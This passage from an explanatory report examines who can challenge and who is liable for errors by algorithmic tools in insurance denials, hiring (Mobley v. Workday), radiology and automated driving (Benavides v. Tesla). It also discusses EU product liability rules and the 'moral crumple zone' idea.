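117 × 0.817 ≈ 96 refusals overturned

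This leaves 883 refusals that nobody challenged. If they were as weak as the ones people appealed, about 720 more patients would have won by appealing. The real number is probably lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs overlook this when they say nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate, which they base on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. A high success rate among a few appeals shows that many refusals were wrong, but not what share of all refusals were.

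KFF's figures do not separate denials involving an algorithm from other denials. Appeals are rarer still in the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces, where people challenged fewer than 1 per cent of denied claims in 2023. Insurers upheld 56 per cent of the denials they challenged.

There are no comparable figures for job applicants, and Colorado's law won't produce them. From 2028, the attorney general must report the number of enforcement actions and the number of companies given time to fix a violation. But employers don't have to publish how many people asked for a human review or how many rejections changed as a result. Publishing those two numbers would take little effort and would quickly show whether the right to human review is useful to applicants.

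### Finding faults through individual rights

The case for these rights is that affected people know things that nobody else in the process knows. In 2021 the journalist Maia Szalavitz reported in *Wired* on a woman whose NarxCare opioid score had apparently risen because of drugs prescribed for her pets. Her doctors saw a high score from software that had processed its data as designed, so they had no reason to suspect an error. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, describes a Kaiser Permanente call handler whose hoarse voice caused trouble with software that scored her empathy. Neither problem would have shown up in an average accuracy figure.

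The strongest objection to these rights is that the people who must enforce them have the least information, time and money. Someone rejected for 100 jobs who spends half an hour on each, reading the explanation, checking the data and asking for a review, will spend 50 hours, and most of the vacancies will be gone by the time anyone replies. A sick patient may find even one insurance appeal too much. A right that only persistent people use can widen the gap between them and everyone else.

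Individual requests are also a poor way to find bias, since even a full explanation of one score does not show how the tool treats a whole group. An employer could grant every review request and leave the tool unchanged. For individual corrections to help oversight, the operator would have to record why each decision changed, look for repeated causes and report them to the developer. Ten corrections for misread employment dates, for example, would then lead to a fix that also helps applicants who never complained.

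### Unions and works councils

Representatives can take on some of this work. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled for several Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated. A British drivers' union supported their case. Uber said that staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. A driver acting alone would have found it very hard to challenge Uber's description of its process.

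German works councils, which employees elect, can act before anyone suffers harm. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and to adopt guidelines for selecting people to hire, including guidelines that AI helps to draw up. If a council has to assess an AI system, the law treats hiring an expert as necessary and the employer pays, so employees have someone who can read a technical file. By contrast, Article 26(7) of the AI Act only requires the employer to inform representatives, not to get their consent.

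In the United States, only about 6 per cent of private-sector employees belong to a union, so unions have achieved more through state politics. Johnson reports that California's unions won seven of the nine AI bills they promoted in 2026 after linking them to support for Governor Gavin Newsom's expected presidential campaign. One of the seven keeps licensed health workers as the decision makers in clinical settings (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). That law may protect patients as well as jobs, but Newsom vetoed two other bills on health workers.

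Unions and works councils represent people who already have a job. They may share an applicant's interest in a fair tool, but they can also prefer rules that favour internal candidates, and the 950 people a tool rejected have no elected representative. Patients are in a similar position. A hospital could give its patient advisory group the local error rates and a specialist to explain them. This would be easier for Benda's interested but uncertain patients than each having to question a percentage in a portal.

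## Who is liable when harm occurs

Someone who cannot get a decision changed may still be able to sue over the harm it caused. The prospect of liability also gives companies a reason to prevent errors. Courts mostly apply law that is older than the technology. Under that law, injured people have a fairly clear claim against a doctor, hospital or employer, but a much less certain one against the tool's developer.

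### Four kinds of claim

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and caused them harm. Malpractice is negligence by a professional, who is judged against what a competent member of the same profession would have done. Expert witnesses usually have to tell the court what that is.

Product liability concerns the product, not the conduct of the person using it. In the United States, a developer can be liable for a manufacturing defect, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. Lawyers call this strict liability because even a careful company can have to pay. In practice, many courts judge a design by whether a safer one was available at reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether the developer was negligent.

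| Claim | What the claimant must show | Who usually has to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless conduct that caused harm | Hospital, fleet company or driver |
| Malpractice | Care below the professional standard | Clinician, and often the hospital |
| Product liability | A defect that caused injury | Developer and sellers |
| Discrimination (disparate impact) | A practice that disadvantages a protected group without good justification | Employer, and perhaps a vendor acting as its agent |

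A patient whose brain bleed went unnoticed for three hours might have three claims. The radiologist may have missed something a competent colleague would have seen. The hospital may have left the software running after staff reported problems. The software may have been defective, but this is hard to prove from one case, since even software that works as promised misses some bleeds. The patient must also show that earlier treatment would have improved the outcome.

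FDA clearance doesn't usually protect the developer from liability. Nearly all AI devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which the Supreme Court held in 1996 generally does not block state-law claims about a device's safety. The Court held in 2008 that premarket approval does block most of these claims.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

American lawyers often express reasonable care as a formula from a 1947 opinion by the judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden *B* was less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

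*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a hospital could catch a fault in its scan software for $15,000. If it does nothing, there is a 4 per cent chance of an injury costing $1 million. The expected loss of $40,000 is more than the cost of the check, so skipping the check is negligent.

Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the formula breaks down when software finds patterns people cannot see, because the burden of verifying its output approaches infinity. That may be true for a doctor looking at one scan, but a hospital can compare 500 outputs with the patients' final diagnoses, at a cost it can calculate beforehand. This difficulty is therefore a reason to put the duty on the hospital instead of the doctor.

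A more awkward problem is that the formula applies to one party at a time. If 50 hospitals have the same fault and the developer could fix it for $200,000, then the developer and all 50 hospitals are negligent if nobody acts, although only one of them needs to. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost:

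| | Cost if the developer fixes it | Cost if hospitals catch it | Who should bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault shared by 50 hospitals | $200,000 | 50 × $15,000 = $750,000 | Developer |
| Fault peculiar to one hospital | $200,000 | $15,000 | Hospital |

Once 14 hospitals share the same fault, the developer can fix it at lower cost than the hospitals can. A fault found at only one hospital might be a network setting that keeps scans from one emergency room from reaching the software.

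Making the developer liable for the shared fault gets it fixed without 50 negotiations. In theory, making the hospitals liable should lead to much the same result, because each of the 50 could pay the developer $4,000 to fix the fault, which is much less than $15,000. But the hospitals may not know that they share a fault, and each would prefer the others to pay.

The principle is harder to apply in court than a table suggests. A developer can only fix faults it hears about, and hospitals that bear none of the cost have less reason to report them. This is a reason to divide the loss, as courts often do. The costs of preventing harm are also seldom known. Htin asserts that developers can build interpretation tools into a model for much less than all its users would spend on oversight, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible for a widely sold scan tool, but much less so for one that a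 hospital has retrained on its own patients' data.

### Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer turned him down. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. If the software has the same fault across employers, suing Workday is more efficient, because a hundred separate cases would each turn up only one employer's records.

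Federal laws against discrimination by race, sex, age and disability apply to employers, and define "employer" to include any agent of an employer. Workday argued that it only sells software. The EEOC (2024) filed a brief supporting Mobley, a year before it began to retreat from such cases.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case go ahead. She held that an outside company can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated a traditional part of their role to it, such as rejecting applicants, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had done so with Workday. She dismissed his claim that Workday intended to discriminate. She also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it does not find workers for employers.

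Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical. In it, a vendor designs a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers that buy it do not know this. The employers did not intend to discriminate, so if the law does not cover the vendor, apparently nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. She concluded that Congress had closed this gap by including agents.

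Under this theory, a vendor whose software merely applies a rule set by the employer is no more liable than the maker of a spreadsheet program used to sort applicants by age. Real tools may fall between this case and those the theory covers. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that, according to the plaintiffs, Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce their biases. Workday disputes this. If it is true, the vendor's method copied a bias that came from the employer.

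### From one applicant to 15,000

Four other applicants over 40 joined Mobley, and in May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action. People must opt in to a collective action, unlike a class action for damages, which normally includes everyone in the group who doesn't opt out. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend.

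Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so a notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination did not excuse a company from notice. But at this stage the plaintiffs had to meet only a low standard, plausibly alleging that they had all faced the same system. The only immediate result was that people would be told about the case.

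The plaintiffs' lawyers then nearly lost their chance to take the case further. The court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) found strong signs that they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had sent no subpoenas to Workday's customers, although they had received a customer list in October 2025 and had said evidence from those customers was central to keeping the collective together.

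Later rulings in 2026 matter more for other cases. On 6 March, Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring age claims based on disparate impact. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing dismisses Workday's arguments on this point as sketchy. That seems too confident, because two federal appeals courts covering states that include Illinois and Florida have ruled against applicants on the same question. Law360's running record of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, reports that in July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately. The age claim could therefore survive a trial and still fail on appeal.

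On 29 May a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. She found that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), but outsiders can't check this against the protected data. The ruling may still lead more companies to test, since testing through lawyers reduces their risk of creating evidence against themselves, but applicants benefit only if the companies act on the results.

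On 22 June Lin let claims under California law go ahead. Maatman and colleagues, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that under this law Workday is liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin also allowed a claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators". Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment history as an example.

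### The arguments before the March 2027 hearing

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action. Dayton's BIN 1340 reports their figures for 2024, which come from a Workday witness: more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers. That is about 7.6 offers for every 100 applications. If every application had that chance of success, independently of the others, a run of 100 rejections would occur about once in 2,700 times:

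(1 − 0.076)^100 ≈ 0.0004

This makes Mobley's record unusual, but it is not evidence of discrimination. His chances may have been below average for lawful reasons, and any weakness in his CV would have counted against him each time. Among many millions of people, some would also have such a run of rejections by bad luck. Only figures for whole groups can show whether there was discrimination, which is why the plaintiffs want to sue together.

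Workday filed two responses on 10 November. One opposes the class action, and the other asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its main arguments:

- Two different companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data. Each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
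- Recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court could judge only job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.
- For most of those who joined the collective, there is no evidence that the AI scored them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- The plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not.

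The last argument is weaker than it looks. People join a case like this because employers rejected them, so their accounts will describe many rejections whether or not the software is biased. A useful comparison would need the success rates of all applicants, young and old, at both kinds of employer.

The missing ages are a much more serious problem for the plaintiffs. They have to prove that the software disadvantaged people over 40, and they can't do that without some measure of age. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation dates could stand in for age in deciding whom to notify. The same dates could support a statistical analysis, though some older applicants leave them off their CVs.

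To argue for a group case, the plaintiffs can cite Lin's 2025 reasoning that whether a scoring system disadvantages older people is one question with one answer, even if employers give its scores different weight. Workday replies that there were several systems and many settings. Much therefore depends on how far customers could change what the features did, and the evidence on that is disputed.

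No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Few would, because one rejected applicant's damages would rarely pay for a statistical expert.

Workday's defence that recruiters make the decisions implies that applicants should sue the employers, and more than 11,500 organisations use its software. An employer is liable for its own hiring whether or not that defence succeeds. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could sue the vendor as well as the employer.

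### Connecticut's rule on blaming the software

Mills reports that a Connecticut law, SB 5, has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, and calls this the strictest provision on employer liability in any state. The law may change little in practice. Lin's 2024 ruling cites long-standing authority that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to someone else, and employers can be liable for disparate impact whatever they intended.

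The rule still saves applicants from having to argue the point, because an employer can no longer expect to persuade a Connecticut court that an unexplained ranking was the vendor's responsibility. But it does not give applicants the employer's selection figures, which they still need to prove their case.

### A driver who shares the blame, and a car without one

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided fault between a driver and Tesla, which made his car's automated system. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so he had to supervise it. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it, and the car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

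Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control, and he admitted he was not watching the road. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive, and used marketing that encouraged them to trust it too much.

In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued the losses at $129 million and added $200 million to punish Tesla:

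0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

McGee had already settled. After the verdict, Tesla said it would appeal. It also asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in February 2026. The verdict shows that even when a driver was obviously careless, a jury can hold the developer partly liable for a design that makes carelessness more likely. But juries in two earlier California cases sided with Tesla, so this verdict does not establish that developers of level 2 systems will usually share the blame.

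If the same crash had involved a robotaxi with nobody inside, there would have been no driver to bear 67 per cent of the liability. The company would have owed $129 million, excluding punitive damages, instead of about $43 million. The British scheme generally protects even a person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

Other people on the road can still share the fault. In the 2023 Cruise crash, a human driver hit the pedestrian first and fled. Under California law, each party at fault may have to pay all of a victim's medical bills and lost income, but only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. In such a case, the robotaxi company is usually the only defendant with enough money to pay.

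To prove that a car's software was defective, a victim may have to hire engineers and obtain the company's data. In the Benavides case, an expert for the plaintiffs recovered crash data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it could not find. Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed a simpler test, under which the company would be liable if a human who drove as the car did would have been negligent. If a car drove past a school bus's stop arm and hit a child, nobody would need to examine its code to apply this test. The test is less useful when the software makes a mistake that no human would make but that looks harmless beforehand.

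### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

A radiologist who rejects a correct flag leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can show to a jury. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested the effect in a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*. They asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table gives the share who thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care:

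| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it and the radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

The AI's finding counted heavily against the radiologist, but the radiologist got no clear protection when the AI found nothing. A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to accept more flags, including false ones. At Hospital B in the earlier example, only one flag in seven is right. A jury would hear about the one flag the radiologist wrongly dismissed, but not about the six dismissed correctly. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient, at least in the brain bleed case, so hospitals have another reason to measure the AI's error rates locally.

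In a later experiment by the same group, about three-quarters of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result available. Only about half did when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. Recording an independent opinion first may therefore protect the doctor as well as the patient.

In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues found a similar preference for agreement among 2,000 mock jurors who judged a doctor's choice of drug dose. Accepting the AI's advice to give standard treatment reduced the doctor's risk of liability, but rejecting its advice to give unusual treatment had no similar effect.

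Participants in such experiments read a short description alone, whereas a real jury hears opposing experts and deliberates, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The size of the effect in court is therefore uncertain. Still, radiologists and their insurers may act on the expectation that juries will react this way, which is enough to change how a radiologist responds to a flag.

### How contracts and insurance move the loss

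Hospitals and vendors can decide by contract who ultimately pays. A vendor may disclaim any guarantee that its software is accurate, state that clinicians remain responsible for every decision, and cap what it will pay the hospital. It may also ask for an indemnity, a promise that the hospital will cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha warned hospitals about such terms in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024 and advised them to negotiate.

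Suppose a hospital pays $60,000 a year for scan software, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. A patient wins $2 million from the hospital over a late diagnosis, and the software was half to blame. If the damages were divided by fault, the vendor would pay $1 million. Under the cap, it pays $60,000, and the hospital or its insurer pays the other $1.94 million.

The patient did not sign this contract and can still sue the vendor, but the hospital may end up paying if it has agreed to indemnify the vendor. The party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost then has much less reason to do so. In the shared-fault example, 50 such contracts would cap the developer's total liability to its customers at $3 million, however much harm the fault did. Avoiding that liability would still justify a $200,000 fix for a severe fault, but an indemnity could remove even this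 incentive.

A cap can also be sensible, because a vendor charging $60,000 a year cannot insure every patient at 50 hospitals without raising its price, and it does not control how staff use the software. A better contract would cap the vendor's liability for losses caused by the hospital's own use but leave the vendor fully liable for faults in its updates. Small hospitals may lack the leverage to negotiate such a contract.

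A vendor's indemnity is also worth no more than the vendor can pay. If a vendor accepts liability up to $5 million but has only $1 million and no insurance, the hospital can recover only $1 million. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) builds this limit into a formal model of penalty clauses and notes that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A hospital should therefore ask to see the vendor's insurance policy before relying on an indemnity.

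Insurers can also encourage prevention. Htin points out that a company will adopt a safety measure if it costs less than the premium it saves, and that an insurer can see patterns across many clients. This works only if the insurer can tell careful clients from careless ones. Without reliable data on how often a tool fails, it may charge every client the same or refuse to cover AI at all.

In Britain, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the developer. The victim does not have to wait for the insurer and the developer to settle who was at fault, even if their dispute over the software takes years.

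### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it. The 1985 rules still cover products marketed earlier. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, so a developer can be strictly liable when defective software kills or injures someone or damages their property. The developer can also be liable for faults in later updates it controls. A company that substantially modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's liability. Companies cannot use a contract to take away an injured person's rights under the directive.

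The directive also makes a case easier to prove, in several steps:

1. If the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
2. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the claimant can succeed by showing that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes it.
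4. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence of its own.

If complexity makes the causal link too hard to explain, the court must presume it, but only if the claimant shows that the link is likely. Htin mentions the first condition and omits the second. A patient could not win just by pointing out that a neural network is hard to understand. An expert might use the software's logs and the scan to show that an update probably caused the software to fail, without explaining how the model reached its answer.

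These rules help patients and road users but not rejected job applicants, because the directive does not cover lost job opportunities or discrimination. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people bring claims based on fault. It included access to evidence about high-risk systems and a presumption linking a company's fault to the AI's output. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and Bauer writes that there is no successor proposal.

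Existing EU law narrows the gap by requiring an employer to disprove discrimination once an applicant has established facts that suggest it. But those facts are hard to get. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, although a national court may consider an employer's complete refusal to give information.

### Does the nearest human take the blame?

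The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame a human who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the human in Elish's account absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, where investigators and the press focused on the operators' mistakes.

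Htin applies the idea to Uber's crash in Tempe, where prosecutors charged only the safety driver while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The unequal treatment fits Elish's description, but that description also assumes the driver lacked control, and she could have chosen not to watch television. McGee fits even less well, because he was pressing the accelerator and the jury put a third of the fault on Tesla.

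This is partly because people who want compensation sue whoever can pay, normally a company, while prosecutors and professional bodies look for a person who behaved badly. If a child had been hurt when a remote assistant gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus, the family would almost certainly have sued Waymo, and the assistant would have had more to fear from a prosecutor than from the family.

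Radiologists match Elish's account most closely. The hospital decides how many scans they read, the vendor decides how often the software raises false alarms, and mock jurors are harsher on the radiologist when the software was right. An insurer may pay the whole settlement, but if it pays on the doctor's behalf, the payment is recorded under the doctor's name in a federal database that hospitals check before letting a doctor practise there.

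In hiring, by contrast, a recruiter who follows a biased ranking is unlikely to be held personally liable under the laws on race, sex and age discrimination. Lin's 2024 ruling discusses an earlier decision by the federal appeals court for the western states that individual supervisors are not personally liable under those laws. Workday, however, argues that it should not be liable because of recruiters' role in hiring decisions.

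Defenders of individual liability reply that it keeps reviewers careful. A radiologist who could never be liable might approve outputs without looking, and a safety driver might watch television more often. This is a good argument for penalising conduct that the person could easily have avoided, but a much weaker one for penalising errors that a conscientious reviewer would also miss. In the experiments on human review, even trained and experienced people followed wrong advice, and the threat of a lawsuit does not give them better information. It may instead make them accept more flags, so that more healthy patients have unnecessary tests.

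The appeals court's reasoning suggests that making employers liable is another way to keep reviewers careful. The court expected an employer that has to pay for its employees' discrimination to correct their behaviour quickly. A hospital or robotaxi company that has to pay for its reviewers' errors can likewise discipline someone who ignores the screen. It can also give reviewers fewer scans or shorter shifts, which they usually can't arrange themselves.
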